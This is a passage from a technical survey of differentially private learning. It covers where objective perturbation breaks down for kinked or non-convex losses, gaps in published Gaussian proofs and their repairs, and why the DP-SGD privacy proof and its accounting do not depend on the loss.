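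With more parameters, the leak lets someone test whether a particular record was in the training data. A record's kink lies on the hyperplane where its margin is exactly 1, and the released classifier lies exactly on that hyperplane with positive probability. The test is to calculate the record's margin and check whether it equals 1.

The same defect is easier to recognise in the absolute loss. Bassily, Smith and Thakurta (2014), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization: Efficient Algorithms and Tight Error Bounds*, point out that a median is usually one of the data points, so publishing it can reveal a record outright. Objective perturbation often still outputs that exact data point. Suppose 5,000 labels lie above 0.1, another 5,000 lie below 0, and one person's label is exactly 0. The slope of that person's absolute loss jumps from −1 to 1 at zero, so every b between −1 and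 1 gives the output 0. At ε′ = 1, this happens with probability 0.39. If the person's label were 0.1 instead, the output 0 would require b = 1 exactly, which has probability zero. For the quantile loss, the slope jumps by 1 at every level τ, so the interval of b that outputs a data point exactly is half as wide but still has positive probability.

Step 1 of the proof fails because a range of noise values corresponds to one output. Step 5 also fails because a kink amounts to infinite curvature, so no finite c exists. Output perturbation avoids both problems by adding continuous noise to the minimiser itself, so no single point has positive probability.

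### Why the Huber loss keeps the guarantee

The Huber loss has no kink, but its second derivative jumps, so the matrix A is undefined for some values of θ. For the hinge loss with a rounded corner, A is undefined when some record's margin is exactly 1 − h or 1 + h. The values of θ that meet each condition for a given record form a hyperplane, which has no volume.

Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that these outputs can be ignored. The formula in step 1 gives b as a continuous, piecewise linear function of θ, so it maps a hyperplane of outputs to a set of noise vectors that also has no volume. Noise with a density falls in such a set with probability zero. There are finitely many of these hyperplanes, two for each record, so the proof can exclude them and bound the ratio everywhere else. This bounds the probability of every set of outputs, as differential privacy requires, but not the density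 at every point.

The true hinge loss has a kink where a record's margin is exactly 1. The outputs that meet this condition lie on a hyperplane, so they have zero volume, as in the Huber case. But each of these outputs corresponds to a segment of noise vectors, and together the segments fill a slab with positive volume, whereas the corresponding noise vectors in the Huber case have zero volume.

The same reasoning covers the Huber loss for regression. Its second derivative is at most 1 for every threshold k, so at n = 10,000 and Λ = 0.01 the determinants use up at most 2 ln(1.01), or about 0.02, of ε. The noise has to grow in proportion to k, the largest slope, but the labels can take any value. Huber is therefore the only convex robust regression loss in the table that works with objective perturbation as it stands.

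### Kinks that do not depend on the data

A kink in the penalty does not break privacy, even though, like a kink in the loss, it gives some outputs a positive probability. The lasso, the best-known example, penalises the sum of the absolute values of the parameters, which sets many of them to exactly zero. Chaudhuri and colleagues excluded the lasso because their proof requires a twice-differentiable penalty. Kifer and colleagues removed that restriction.

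The one-parameter case shows why. Suppose |θ| is added to n times the objective, and let s be the slope at θ = 0 on dataset D of all the other terms except the noise term. The output is exactly 0 when b lies between −s − 1 and −s + 1. On D′ the slope is some s′ within 2 of s, so the output is 0 when b lies in an interval of the same length, shifted by at most 2. Both datasets can produce exact zeros, with probabilities that differ by a factor of at most e^ε′, so an exact zero reveals little about any one record. In the hinge example, by contrast, replacing a record moved the kink.

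To turn this into a general proof, Kifer and colleagues use a limit theorem. Suppose a sequence of algorithms all use the same random vector b, and all are (ε, δ)-differentially private with the same ε and δ. If their outputs converge to those of another algorithm for every dataset and every value of b, then that algorithm is also (ε, δ)-differentially private. This holds even if every algorithm in the sequence has a smooth output density and the limit puts positive probability on single points.

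They apply the theorem twice. First, they smooth the penalty by averaging it over smaller and smaller neighbourhoods. Each smoothed problem satisfies the conditions of the earlier proof, and the minimisers converge to the minimiser of the original problem. Second, they replace a hard constraint on the parameters with a term that raises the objective outside the permitted region, then increase that term until the minimiser stays inside.

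This works because ε stays the same however sharply the penalty bends. The penalty contributes equally to A and A′, and its extra curvature can only bring their determinants closer together. When a kinked loss is smoothed instead, ε depends on how sharply the loss bends. A hinge loss rounded over a width h has c = 1/(2h), so the determinant bound 2 ln(1 + c/(nΛ)) grows without limit as h shrinks towards zero. Each rounded version is private, but no single ε covers all of them, so the theorem gives no guarantee for the true hinge, and the counterexample confirms that no such guarantee is possible.

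The limit theorem gives a second proof for the Huber loss, because smoother losses can approach it without exceeding its bounds on slope and curvature. Kifer and colleagues' theorem for objective perturbation assumes that the loss has a continuous Hessian of rank at most one and that the objective includes a minimum quadratic penalty.

### What rounding the kink costs

The obvious remedy for a kinked loss is to round the kink and accept a finite c. The algorithm of Chaudhuri and colleagues first subtracts the determinant cost from ε. If anything remains, it becomes ε′. If nothing remains, the algorithm raises the penalty until the determinants cost exactly ε/2, and uses the other half for the noise. The extra penalty is then

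c/(n(e^(ε/4) − 1)) − Λ.

For n = 10,000, Λ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the rounded hinge gives these values, where d is the number of parameters.

| Rounding width h | c | Determinant cost at Λ = 0.01 | Extra penalty | ε′ left for the noise | Average length of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.098 | none | 0.902 | 2.2d |
| 0.01 | 50 | 0.811 | none | 0.189 | 10.6d |
| 0.001 | 500 | 3.58 | 0.166 | 0.5 | 4d |

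A width of 0.1 uses up about a tenth of ε. At 0.001, the determinant term alone exceeds ε, so the algorithm has to raise the penalty from 0.01 to about 0.176. The larger penalty pulls the parameters much more strongly towards zero.

The middle row shows a weakness in the rule. Because a little of ε remains, the algorithm adds no penalty and draws a noise vector more than twice as long as in the row below. An extra penalty of 0.0076 would reduce the determinant's share of ε to 0.5 and leave ε′ = 0.5. The privacy proof allows a user to add this penalty, provided the decision does not depend on the data.

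With Watkins and Arora's halved determinant term, the values in the first two rows are 0.049 and 0.405. In the third row, splitting ε in half would require an extra penalty of 0.067 instead of 0.166. Chaudhuri and colleagues also give a version of the rounded hinge that uses a fourth-degree polynomial and is twice differentiable everywhere. Its c is 3/(4h), which raises the unhalved term at h = 0.1 from 0.098 to 0.145.

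No better proof could remove the privacy loss from the determinant. In the example with 10,000 records, if the hinge is rounded with h = 0.001, the penalty contributes 100 to A at f = 1, and the record with x = 1 contributes 500. Replacing that record lowers A from 600 to 100. The density of outputs near 1 drops by a factor of at least 6, which is exactly 1 + c/(nΛ), and ln 6 is about 1.79.

The calculation also shows that a theorem in Chaudhuri and Sarwate is wrong. The theorem guarantees (ε, 0)-differential privacy for any differentiable loss with a bounded gradient difference, provided the objective is strictly convex. Its proof compares the noise densities but leaves out the determinants. The rounded hinge is differentiable for every h above zero, yet the density ratio in this example is at least 1 + 1/(200h), which exceeds any fixed e^ε once h is small enough. The guarantee therefore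 also requires the bound on the second derivative.

Rounding the kink preserves privacy if the user accounts for it, but it reduces accuracy for every choice of h. Bassily, Smith and Thakurta prove the reduction in accuracy for a hinge-type loss with one parameter and a constant ε below 1. For every h, they construct a dataset of n records on which the expected total loss exceeds its minimum by at least a constant times √n.

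The result comes from two datasets, one for a large rounding width h and one for a small h. In the first, a third of the records pull the parameter one way from a kink and two thirds pull it the other way. The true minimiser is at the kink, but the minimiser of the rounded loss is a distance proportional to h away, which adds order nh to the total loss. The second dataset is almost evenly balanced, so only a weak slope leads to the true minimiser. Privacy requires a penalty proportional to 1/h, which outweighs the slope and keeps the parameter near zero. The added loss is then of order 1/h, up to a maximum of order n. The two added losses balance at h = 1/√n, where each is of order √n.

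For comparison, the same paper shows that noisy gradient descent, which adds noise at every step and needs no rounding, has an expected excess of order √d/ε, up to logarithmic factors. With one parameter and a fixed ε, this excess hardly grows with n. At n = 10,000, √n is 100, so the gap is large even if the constants are unfavourable. When the loss is already smooth, objective perturbation matches the √d/ε rate, so the disadvantage comes from rounding a kink and not from objective perturbation in general.

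### A gap in the Gaussian proof

The Gaussian version of the proof contained a mistake for about a decade. Redberg, Koskela and Wang (2023) identify and fix it in *Improving the Privacy and Practicality of Objective Perturbation*, and they credit Agarwal and co-authors with finding it independently the same year.

The mistake is in the noise ratio. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the ratio depends on the inner product of b with g, the gradient of the added or removed record. The proof evaluates g at the released parameters, which depend on b, but Kifer and colleagues treated g as a fixed vector of length L. The inner product would then be a normal variable with standard deviation at most Lσ. Because g depends on b, it could in principle point in the same direction as b, which would make the inner product about Lσ√d. With 10,000 parameters, that is 100 times larger than Lσ.

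In a generalised linear model, g is always a multiple of the record's feature vector x, so only its sign and length can depend on the noise. The inner product is then at most L times the size of b's component along x, and that component is a single normal variable whatever d is. Redberg and colleagues therefore restore a bound without √d for these models, but their bound for other losses still depends on the dimension. The Gaussian proof thus uses the restriction to generalised linear models twice, here and in the determinants.

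Redberg and colleagues' new accounting is also tighter than the 2012 formula. If the loss is linear in θ, the minimiser is a rescaled sum of the data and the noise, so objective perturbation reduces to the Gaussian mechanism. No valid analysis can therefore prove a stronger privacy guarantee than that of the Gaussian mechanism with sensitivity L and the same σ. In the cases they plot, the new bounds come much closer to this limit than the 2012 formula did.

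### Stopping before the exact minimum

Step 1 of the proof recovers b from the condition that the gradient is exactly zero. A solver that stops early returns a point where the gradient is not exactly zero, so the proof does not apply to the point the user publishes.

In 2019, Iyengar and co-authors proposed a remedy called Approximate Minima Perturbation. The solver runs on the perturbed objective until the gradient norm falls below a tolerance τ, and the user then adds a small amount of Gaussian noise to the result. Redberg and colleagues explain the method as two combined releases. The guarantee of objective perturbation covers the exact minimiser, and the guarantee of the Gaussian mechanism covers the solver's error, which is the difference between the point it returns and the exact minimiser.

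Strong convexity keeps the privacy loss from the second part small. If the objective is a sum over records with a penalty of strength λ = nΛ, the returned point lies within τ/λ of the exact minimiser, so the errors on neighbouring datasets differ by at most 2τ/λ. Redberg and colleagues use τ = 0.01 and output noise with standard deviation 0.15. With λ = 100, the errors differ by at most 0.0002, far less than the standard deviation of the noise.

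The guarantee depends only on the size of the final gradient, so the user can try any number of solvers and learning rates without using up more privacy. With DP-SGD, every trial run on the data uses up some privacy. In Redberg and colleagues' experiments with logistic regression on the Adult dataset at ε = 0.1, objective perturbation reached 81.4% accuracy. DP-SGD reached 78.3% when they counted the privacy used in tuning and 81.6% when they didn't. At ε = 8, with tuning counted, objective perturbation reached 84.0% and DP-SGD 83.7%.

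The method also extends to losses with unbounded gradients, such as the squared loss, if each record's gradient is clipped to a norm of at most C. For a convex generalised linear model, the clipped gradients are the gradients of another convex loss with the same smoothness constant. Clipping satisfies the Lipschitz condition but doesn't remove kinks. The absolute loss already has a bounded gradient, and clipping it to a smaller norm only shrinks the gradient's jump at the kink, so an interval of noise values still leads to a single output.

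Watkins and Arora report another variant, in which Cortild and Cartis (2026) perturb the objective with a random quadratic function instead of a linear one. The guarantee assumes that the loss is smooth, that the rank of its Hessian is limited, and that the distance between records' gradients is bounded at one publicly known point. When the solver stops early, they too add Gaussian noise to the output in proportion to the optimisation error. This variant requires the user to know less about the gradients, but its guarantee still does not cover a loss with a kink.

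Watkins and Arora add noise only once. They draw a Gaussian vector z, run N steps of ordinary gradient descent on the perturbed objective, and release the last iterate w_N. Since the gradient at w_N is not zero, they cannot solve for z as in step 1. They prove that, for z in a large bounded region, different values of z still give different values of w_N after enough steps, and that the map from z to w_N and its inverse are both smooth. The change of variables then works as before, and the small probability that z falls outside the region is included in δ.

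The determinant is the difficult part. With step size η, each step multiplies the effect of z on the current iterate by I − ηH, where H is the Hessian at that iterate, and adds a direct effect of −η. After N steps, the total effect is a sum of products of matrices from different points along the path, and such a sum could in principle be singular. Watkins and Arora compare it with the sum for a Hessian fixed at its final value, which they can calculate exactly. The two sums are close if the Hessian changes only gradually as the iterates converge, so the proof requires a loss whose second derivative is Lipschitz.

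The logistic loss meets this condition. With a million records, 10,000 parameters and a penalty of 0.01, their main theorem guarantees ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁷ after 1,319 steps, and a more precise version gives the same guarantee after 519. The starting point must be fixed in advance or chosen independently of the noise. Watkins and Arora construct a case in which starting from a multiple of z makes the noise cancel exactly, so the output is deterministic and has no privacy.

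The Huber loss does not meet the condition, because its second derivative jumps at the threshold. For exact minimisation, the proof could discard the few outputs at which the second derivative is undefined. That argument does not directly extend to gradient descent, because the iterates can cross a threshold, where the Hessian changes abruptly, on the way to an output where everything is well defined. This gap in the proof is not a counterexample, so gradient descent with the Huber loss may still be private.

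For the hinge loss, the fourth-degree rounding satisfies the condition, and its second derivative has a Lipschitz constant of 3/(2h²). The required number of steps depends on that constant only through a logarithm, but it grows roughly in proportion to 1/h because a narrower rounding has larger curvature. Someone who wants to keep the Huber loss and stop early can use Approximate Minima Perturbation. Redberg and colleagues' version already allows clipped losses, whose second derivatives jump where the clipping begins.

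## Objective perturbation without convexity, and networks made convex

The privacy proof for objective perturbation works backwards from the released parameters θ to the noise b that produced them. In a neural network, b = −n∇J(θ) is still the only noise vector that makes θ a stationary point (a point with zero gradient), but the objective perturbed by a given b can have many stationary points. The solver's starting point, its step sizes and the data determine which one it returns. The density of the output therefore gains an extra factor, the probability that the solver returns θ given b, and the proof doesn't limit how much one record can change this probability.

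### Exact minimisation is not enough

A solver that always found the global minimum would remove that choice. Objective perturbation would then be private in the earlier two-valley example, where output perturbation was unworkable. The records in that example differed only in a linear term sᵢw, which the random term bw masks directly, and the released w is always close to −1 or 1.

This stops working when records also differ in curvature. Let w lie between −2 and 2, and let all n records have the loss (w² − 1)²/4. The minima are at −1 and 1, and any nonzero b moves the lower one outwards, so the output always has |w| > 1. If one record's loss is changed to w⁴/4, the minima move in to ±√(1 − 1/n), and every b between −1 and 1 gives an output with |w| < 1, which was impossible with the original records. With the noise density ¼exp(−|b|/2) from the previous section, this happens with probability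 0.39, so δ must be at least 0.39 for every n and every ε. Both losses are smooth, and their slopes differ by at most 2, as the noise scale requires. Adding a penalty with Λ = 0.01 hardly changes the result.

The determinant step also fails, because one record's Hessian no longer has rank one. For a network with two weights in sequence and the squared loss ½(1 − ab)², the Hessian at a = b = 0 has eigenvalues 1 and −1, so a single record adds curvature in one direction and removes it in another. Even for convex losses, the bound that Redberg and colleagues give without the rank-one condition grows with the number of parameters. ReLU units also bring back the kink problem, since each has a kink where its input is zero, and the location of that kink depends partly on the data.

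The newer variants of objective perturbation still assume a convex loss, including the gradient-descent version by Watkins and Arora and the version with a random quadratic term in *Quadratic Objective Perturbation* (2026).

### Minimising over a grid

*Oracle Efficient Private Non-Convex Optimization* (Neel, Roth and colleagues, 2019) gives two forms of objective perturbation whose privacy proofs do not use convexity. Both assume an optimisation oracle, a solver that always finds the global minimum or comes within a known tolerance of it.

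The first algorithm restricts the parameters to a finite set of points that lie at least τ apart and have norm at most D. A record's loss may differ between two points by at most G times their distance. Any loss with values between 0 and 1 satisfies this with G = 1/τ, so kinks and even jumps are allowed. The algorithm divides w by D and appends one coordinate, which turns it into a vector π(w) of length 1. It then draws a Gaussian vector η and releases the exact minimiser of

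Σᵢ ℓᵢ(w) − η·π(w).

The proof compares candidates instead of taking derivatives:

1. Suppose ŵ is the minimiser on D with noise η. Replacing one record can improve a rival v relative to ŵ by at most 2G‖ŵ − v‖.
2. Add c·π(ŵ) to the noise, with c = 4GD²/τ. Because all the vectors π(w) have the same length, this favours ŵ over v by (c/2)‖π(ŵ) − π(v)‖².
3. The points are at least τ apart, so that advantage is at least 2G‖ŵ − v‖. Hence ŵ is also the minimiser on D′ with the shifted noise.
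4. A shift does not stretch volumes, so there is no determinant to bound. It remains to compare the density of η with the density of the shifted noise.

The published version of step 4 contains the mistake that Redberg and colleagues found in the older Gaussian proof. It treats the component of η along π(ŵ) as an ordinary normal variable, but the minimisation tends to produce a ŵ that makes this component large. With the stated noise scale, σ = 7GD²√ln(1/δ)/(τε), the theorem is false in high dimensions.

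A counterexample has 10,000 weights, each −1 or 1, with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶. One record's loss is 1 if the number of negative weights is odd and 0 if it is even. Its replacement has the opposite loss, and all other losses are constant. The noise alone would set the sign of every weight, but flipping at least one of the 10,000 weights nearly always raises the noise term by less than 1, so the single record determines whether the number of negative weights is odd or even. That number is odd with probability of about 0.001 on one dataset and 0.999 on the other.

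The proof can be repaired by using the noise that gives output perturbation its δ = 0 guarantee. If η has density proportional to exp(−ε‖η‖/c), the comparison in step 4 holds for every η, and the algorithm is (ε, 0)-differentially private under replacement, without convexity or smoothness. The drawback is again a longer noise vector, with an average length of (d + 1)c/ε. The average loss exceeds its minimum by at most 2‖η‖/n. For weights of ±1 and losses between 0 and 1, c equals d, so a network with a million such weights would need about two trillion records to bring this bound below 1 at ε = 1.

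Small problems are more promising. Neel and colleagues trained linear classifiers on 15,682 records from the Adult census dataset, with 23 features, by directly minimising the number of misclassified records. An integer-programming solver found the minimum every time, and the classifiers were clearly more accurate than logistic regression trained with DP-SGD. With so few features, correcting the analysis of their Gaussian noise raises ε from 1 to at most about 1.45, so the comparison favours their method but is still informative. They had difficulty running the method with more than 30 features.

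The second algorithm allows continuous parameters in a bounded region and requires losses between 0 and 1 that are Lipschitz in the parameters. It solves many perturbed problems with independent noise, averages the solutions, and adds Laplace noise to the average. A stability result from online learning, which requires neither convexity nor smoothness, limits how far one record can move the expected solution. The oracle that solves the perturbed problems may miss the minimum by up to α, provided the Laplace noise is scaled to account for this error.

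Only the accuracy guarantee needs convexity here, and it does so because the method averages solutions. In the two-valley example, about half the solutions lie near −1 and half near 1, so their average is near 0, at the top of the hump between the valleys. Even for convex losses, the guaranteed error is of order d^(5/4)/√(εn), which is too large to be useful for a model with millions of parameters.

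### When the solver misses the minimum

Ordinary network training does not meet the oracle assumption. *How to Use Heuristics for Differential Privacy* (Neel, Roth and Wu, 2018) distinguishes heuristics that can certify their own success from those that cannot. Integer-programming solvers are certifiable because they report when they fail. SGD on a network is not certifiable, since a zero gradient does not show that a point is the global minimum. Zero training loss does not show this either, because the perturbed objective may be lower elsewhere. Even finding the best linear classifier is computationally hard in the worst case.

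If the solver fails, the privacy guarantee can fail too. Suppose a solver finds the minimum on every dataset except those containing one particular person's record, where it gets stuck and returns its starting point. Anyone who sees the starting point released knows that the record was present. Withholding the result does not help, because refusing to release it reveals the same information. A developer can check accuracy on test data, but this does not show that the solver behaves well on every pair of neighbouring datasets.

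For certifiable solvers, Neel, Roth and Wu give a general conversion that restores a worst-case guarantee, and the later paper applies it to its own algorithms. No comparable conversion is available for SGD. Neel, Roth and Wu also prove that, for some finite sets of candidate models, any efficient private method that releases the exact minimiser of a perturbed objective needs noise that grows polynomially with the number of candidates. Slower private methods have an error that grows only with the logarithm of that number. The difference can be very large, since d binary weights give 2^d candidates.

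### Sampling instead of minimising

The exponential mechanism avoids minimisation altogether. It draws θ at random from a bounded region, with density proportional to exp(−βL(θ)), where L is the average loss and β controls how strongly the draw favours low losses. If each loss lies between 0 and B, replacing one record changes βL(θ) by at most βB/n at every θ. The normalising constant changes by a factor of at most e^(βB/n) as well, so the draw is (ε, 0)-differentially private with

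ε = 2βB/n.

This argument uses no gradients, so it covers non-convex networks and losses with kinks. In the two-valley example, with w between −1.5 and 1.5 and ε = 1, the mechanism is only about 1.3 times as likely to choose the lower valley as the higher one. Replacing one record therefore shifts the odds slightly, whereas exact minimisation would switch valleys.

Robust losses help here. Tukey's loss is at most c²/6 for any label. The absolute loss is unbounded, but subtracting the constant |y| from it leaves the distribution unchanged, and if the network's prediction f lies between −F and F, so does |y − f| − |y|. The guarantee then holds for arbitrary labels with ε = 4βF/n. This argument fails for the squared loss, because an extreme label can make its variation across θ arbitrarily large.

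Drawing the sample is the difficult part. For convex Lipschitz losses, Bassily, Smith and Thakurta give an efficient sampler with optimal error, and *Private Convex Optimization via Exponential Mechanism* (2022) gives an efficient one for non-smooth losses. In *Differentially Private Sampling from Rashomon Sets, and the Universality of Langevin Diffusion* (2022), Ganesh, Thakurta and Upadhyay use Langevin diffusion, the limit of noisy gradient descent as the step size goes to zero. Their (ε, δ) guarantee covers the entire path, so it still holds if the diffusion stops early. It requires Lipschitz and smooth losses, but not convexity.

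Their proof that the path reaches the intended distribution does assume strong convexity. Without it, the diffusion can stay in one valley for a very long time. In the two-valley example with 10,000 records and ε = 1, β is about 1,200 and the typical time to cross the hump is of order e^1,200. The output is still private under the path-based analysis, but its distribution may be far from the intended one. If the privacy claim instead assumes an exact sample from the intended distribution, δ has to include the sampling error.

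*Private (Stochastic) Non-Convex Optimization Revisited* (2023) offers a polynomial-time method for non-convex losses without assuming smoothness. Its error bound is proportional to d and shrinks only with log(nd). With a million parameters, halving the bound obtained from a million records would take at least 10¹⁸ records. Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable, since Ganesh and colleagues prove that, up to logarithmic factors, the worst-case error is at least of order d/(εn) for non-convex losses, compared with √d/(εn) for convex ones.

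### Training only the last layer

A developer can also keep the convex guarantees by making the private part of the training convex. The developer trains a network on public data, freezes every layer except the last, and uses the frozen layers to turn each private record x into a feature vector φ(x). The last layer is a linear model on those features, with loss ℓ(θ·φ(x), y). If ℓ is convex and the developer scales each φ(x) down to a known maximum norm, the earlier proofs apply unchanged. Output perturbation covers the absolute, quantile, Huber and hinge losses, while objective perturbation covers Huber and smoothed versions of the others.

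The Gaussian noise vector is also much shorter. With the earlier settings (n = 10,000, Λ = 0.01, ε = 0.5), its typical length is 5.9 for 768 features, compared with 212 for a million parameters. For classification into K classes, the usual softmax loss depends on K linear combinations of the features instead of one, so it loses the rank-one structure. Training K separate yes-or-no classifiers keeps that structure, but their privacy losses add up.

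The guarantee covers only what the private records contribute to the last layer. It does not protect people whose data went into the frozen layers, even if those data were publicly accessible. Using private records to train the frozen layers, to choose between candidate networks, or to compute an average for rescaling the features needs its own privacy accounting. Because the approach learns no new features, it works well only when the public data resemble the private task.

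### A convex approximation of a ReLU network

*Convex Approximation of Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Hidden State Differential Privacy* (Romijnders and Koskela, 2024) obtains a convex problem without public data, starting from a result by Pilanci and Ergen (2020). In a two-layer ReLU network, each hidden unit is on for some records and off for the others, and for any fixed on-off pattern the unit is linear. Listing all possible patterns therefore turns the training of a sufficiently wide network into a convex problem with the same minimum.

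The full list is far too long. For 60,000 records whose features span 100 dimensions, the bound on the number of patterns exceeds 10³²³. The exact problem also has constraints that depend on the data, and it is not strongly convex. Romijnders and Koskela replace it with an approximation:

1. Draw P random vectors u₁, …, u_P from a normal distribution, without looking at the data.
2. For each record, switch gate i on if uᵢ·x ≥ 0 and off otherwise.
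3. Predict with the sum of x·vᵢ over the gates that are on, and train only the vectors vᵢ.
4. Drop the constraints and add a squared penalty, which makes the objective strongly convex.

The result is a linear model on a longer feature vector, made of P copies of x with the switched-off copies set to zero. For 28 × 28 images, ten classes and P = 64, the model has 501,760 parameters. The gates do not depend on the trained parameters, so the ReLU kinks disappear from the training problem, but any kink in the loss remains. Output perturbation would still work with the absolute loss, but the sensitivity could be up to √P times as large, or eight times for P = 64.

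Romijnders and Koskela train the model with NoisyCGD, which adds noise at every step and goes through fixed batches in a fixed order. Its last-iterate guarantee requires a smooth, strongly convex loss and a step size below 2/β. In their main experiments, they assume the step size is small enough. In a further experiment, they ensure that it is by scaling every image to norm 5. That experiment gave the following test accuracies at δ = 10⁻⁵, averaged over five runs.

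| Training method and model | MNIST, ε = 1.33 | MNIST, ε = 4.76 | CIFAR-10, ε = 1.33 | CIFAR-10, ε = 4.76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD, ReLU network | 91.2% | 93.4% | 41.7% | 46.4% |
| DP-SGD, convex model | 92.5% | 94.5% | 41.5% | 45.3% |
| NoisyCGD, convex model | 91.0% | 93.2% | 41.7% | 45.0% |

The convex model is about as accurate as the small network it replaces. NoisyCGD is no more accurate than DP-SGD on the same model, so its practical advantage is that it uses fixed batches, which are easier to implement than random ones. The ε values don't include the privacy loss from choosing the learning rate. When Romijnders and Koskela tune it privately, with 20 candidates on average, ε rises from 1.33 to 2.88 and from 4.76 to about 8.9.

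The NoisyCGD figures also depend on an unproved step. The proof requires the clipped gradients to be gradients of another convex loss, which they are for a model with one output. With a ten-class softmax loss, a clipped gradient is generally not the gradient of any function, so the theorem does not establish the stated ε for NoisyCGD. The DP-SGD rows do not have this problem.

The approximation has only one hidden layer, and its gates are random and not trained, so it cannot learn which patterns to detect. The paper proves that enough random gates can fit any labels exactly, but the proof assumes features drawn independently from a normal distribution. For data with MNIST's dimensions, the proof requires roughly 42,000 gates, while the experiment above used 64.

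## DP-SGD: why its privacy proof does not depend on the loss

Output and objective perturbation both require a bound on how far one record can move the final result of training, and in a neural network one record can move it a long way. DP-SGD instead limits each record's influence on every training step. Earlier papers had already added noise to gradients, and *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) adapted the method to deep networks. DP-SGD adds noise during training because there is generally no useful, tight description of how a network's final parameters depend on its training data, and adding noise scaled to the worst case to those parameters would ruin the model.

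### The algorithm

Training starts from random parameters θ₀ and runs for T steps. The user sets a learning rate η, an expected batch size B, a clipping threshold C and a noise multiplier σ. Each step has five parts:

1. Draw a random batch, including each of the N records independently with probability q = B/N.
2. For each record in the batch, compute the gradient g of its loss at the current parameters θₜ.
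3. Clip each gradient by dividing it by max(1, ‖g‖/C). A gradient longer than C shrinks to length C, and a shorter one stays as it is.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate, and divide by B.
5. Multiply the result by η and subtract it from θₜ to get θₜ₊₁.

The output is θ_T. Non-private training often clips gradients too, but usually after averaging them. DP-SGD has to clip each record's gradient before averaging, because one very large gradient could otherwise set the direction of the average. Part 4 divides by the fixed number B rather than the number of records drawn, because one record can change that number.

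### The proof

Abadi and colleagues call two datasets neighbours if one is the other with a single record added or removed. Let D be D′ plus one record z. The proof compares how likely training is to produce the same sequence of parameters θ₁, …, θ_T on the two datasets.

1. Fix the current parameters θₜ and the batch, apart from z. Every shared record has the same clipped gradient in both cases, so the two sums differ at most by the clipped gradient of z, a vector v of norm at most C.
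2. Gaussian noise has the same spread in every direction, so only its component along v helps to tell the datasets apart. The comparison reduces to two normal variables with standard deviation σC, one with mean 0 and one with mean ‖v‖ ≤ C. The number of parameters drops out.
3. The record z is in the batch only with probability q. If a step is (ε, δ)-differentially private for a record that is certain to be in the batch, random sampling makes it (ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)), qδ)-differentially private. For ε = 1 and q = 0.01, the new ε is about 0.017. This requires the batches to stay secret.
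4. The update from θₜ to θₜ₊₁ uses the data only through the noisy sum, so it is post-processing.
5. The bounds hold for every possible θₜ, including one that earlier steps computed from the same data. The probability of the whole sequence is a product with one factor per step, each conditional on the steps before it. Composition therefore adds up the privacy losses.

The proof would need smoothness if step 1 did not fix θₜ. Training runs on D and D′ drift apart after the first update, and the shared records then have different gradients in each run. The bolt-on method of Wu, Li and co-authors had to bound that drift, so a kink in the loss weakened its guarantee. DP-SGD's proof instead compares the probabilities of the same path under D and D′, where the shared records' gradients cancel exactly.

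DP-SGD computes each gradient before it draws the noise for that step, so the gradient cannot depend on that noise. This also avoids the mistake in the Gaussian proof for objective perturbation, which did not account for the fact that a gradient can depend on the noise.

For step 5, Abadi and colleagues invented a tighter form of composition, the moments accountant. The privacy loss of an outcome is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability densities on the two datasets. For a range of values λ, the accountant bounds α(λ), the logarithm of the average of exp(λ × privacy loss). These bounds add up over the training steps, and the total gives (ε, δ)-differential privacy with

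δ = min over λ of exp(α(λ) − λε).

With q = 0.01, σ = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵ and 10,000 steps, the accountant gives ε = 1.26, while the best general composition theorem of the time gave 9.34. Both figures assume that each record enters a batch independently. In practice, Abadi and colleagues shuffled the records and split them into batches for efficiency, and their analysis does not cover this procedure.

### Any vector will do, even at a kink

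The proof uses only two facts about the vector that DP-SGD computes for each record: clipping bounds its length, and it depends on other training records only through the current parameters. The central lemma in Abadi and colleagues' paper applies to any function of one record whose output has norm at most 1, whether or not it is a gradient. For example, *Large Scale Private Learning via Low-rank Reparametrization* (2021) replaces the full gradient with a projected one, and the same accounting still applies.

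The proof therefore does not require the loss to be convex, smooth or differentiable. At a kink, the program only needs a rule for choosing a vector to use as the gradient. Deep-learning software usually takes the slope of a ReLU at zero to be 0, and any number from −1 to 1 would work for the absolute loss at its kink. The rule may use the record, the current parameters and random numbers drawn independently of the data.

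The privacy bound holds even if the software computes the wrong gradient, though the error may slow down training. For example, the function relu(w) − relu(−w), where relu(w) = max(0, w), equals w, so its slope is 1 everywhere. Software that sets the ReLU's slope at zero to 0 computes a slope of 0 for this function at w = 0.

The proof fails if the rule for choosing a record's slope depends on other records. Suppose 10,000 records with the single feature x = 1 all have a residual of exactly zero, and the program gives them all slope 1 or all slope −1, whichever sign is more common among the remaining residuals. One extra record could change which sign is more common and so change the sum of gradients by about 20,000, but the noise is scaled for a change of at most C = 1. Batch normalisation, a common network layer that rescales each record's values using averages over the batch, causes the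 same kind of problem.

### A worked example

Suppose DP-SGD runs for 100 steps on the full dataset (q = 1), with noise of standard deviation 20C on the sum of clipped gradients. Two datasets are neighbours if adding or removing one record turns one into the other.

The easiest way to account for this run comes from Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*. They measure privacy by the difficulty of a guessing game. An algorithm is μ-GDP if telling D from D′ by its output is at least as hard as telling a normal variable with mean 0 from one with mean μ, given a single draw and a standard deviation of 1. The Gaussian mechanism has μ equal to the sensitivity divided by the standard deviation of the noise, and composition adds up the squares of μ. Here each step has μ = C/(20C) = 0.05, so the whole run has

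μ = √(100 × 0.05²) = 0.5.

An attacker who accepts a 5% rate of false alarms would then detect the record's presence at most 12.6% of the time. To convert μ to the usual parameters, Dong and colleagues use an exact formula, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function:

δ = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2).

For μ = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, this gives an ε of about 2. Looser accounting gives larger values for the same run.

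| Accounting for the same 100 steps | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|
| Basic composition, with δ = 10⁻⁷ per step | 28.6 |
| Moments accountant | 2.5 |
| Gaussian differential privacy | 2.0 |

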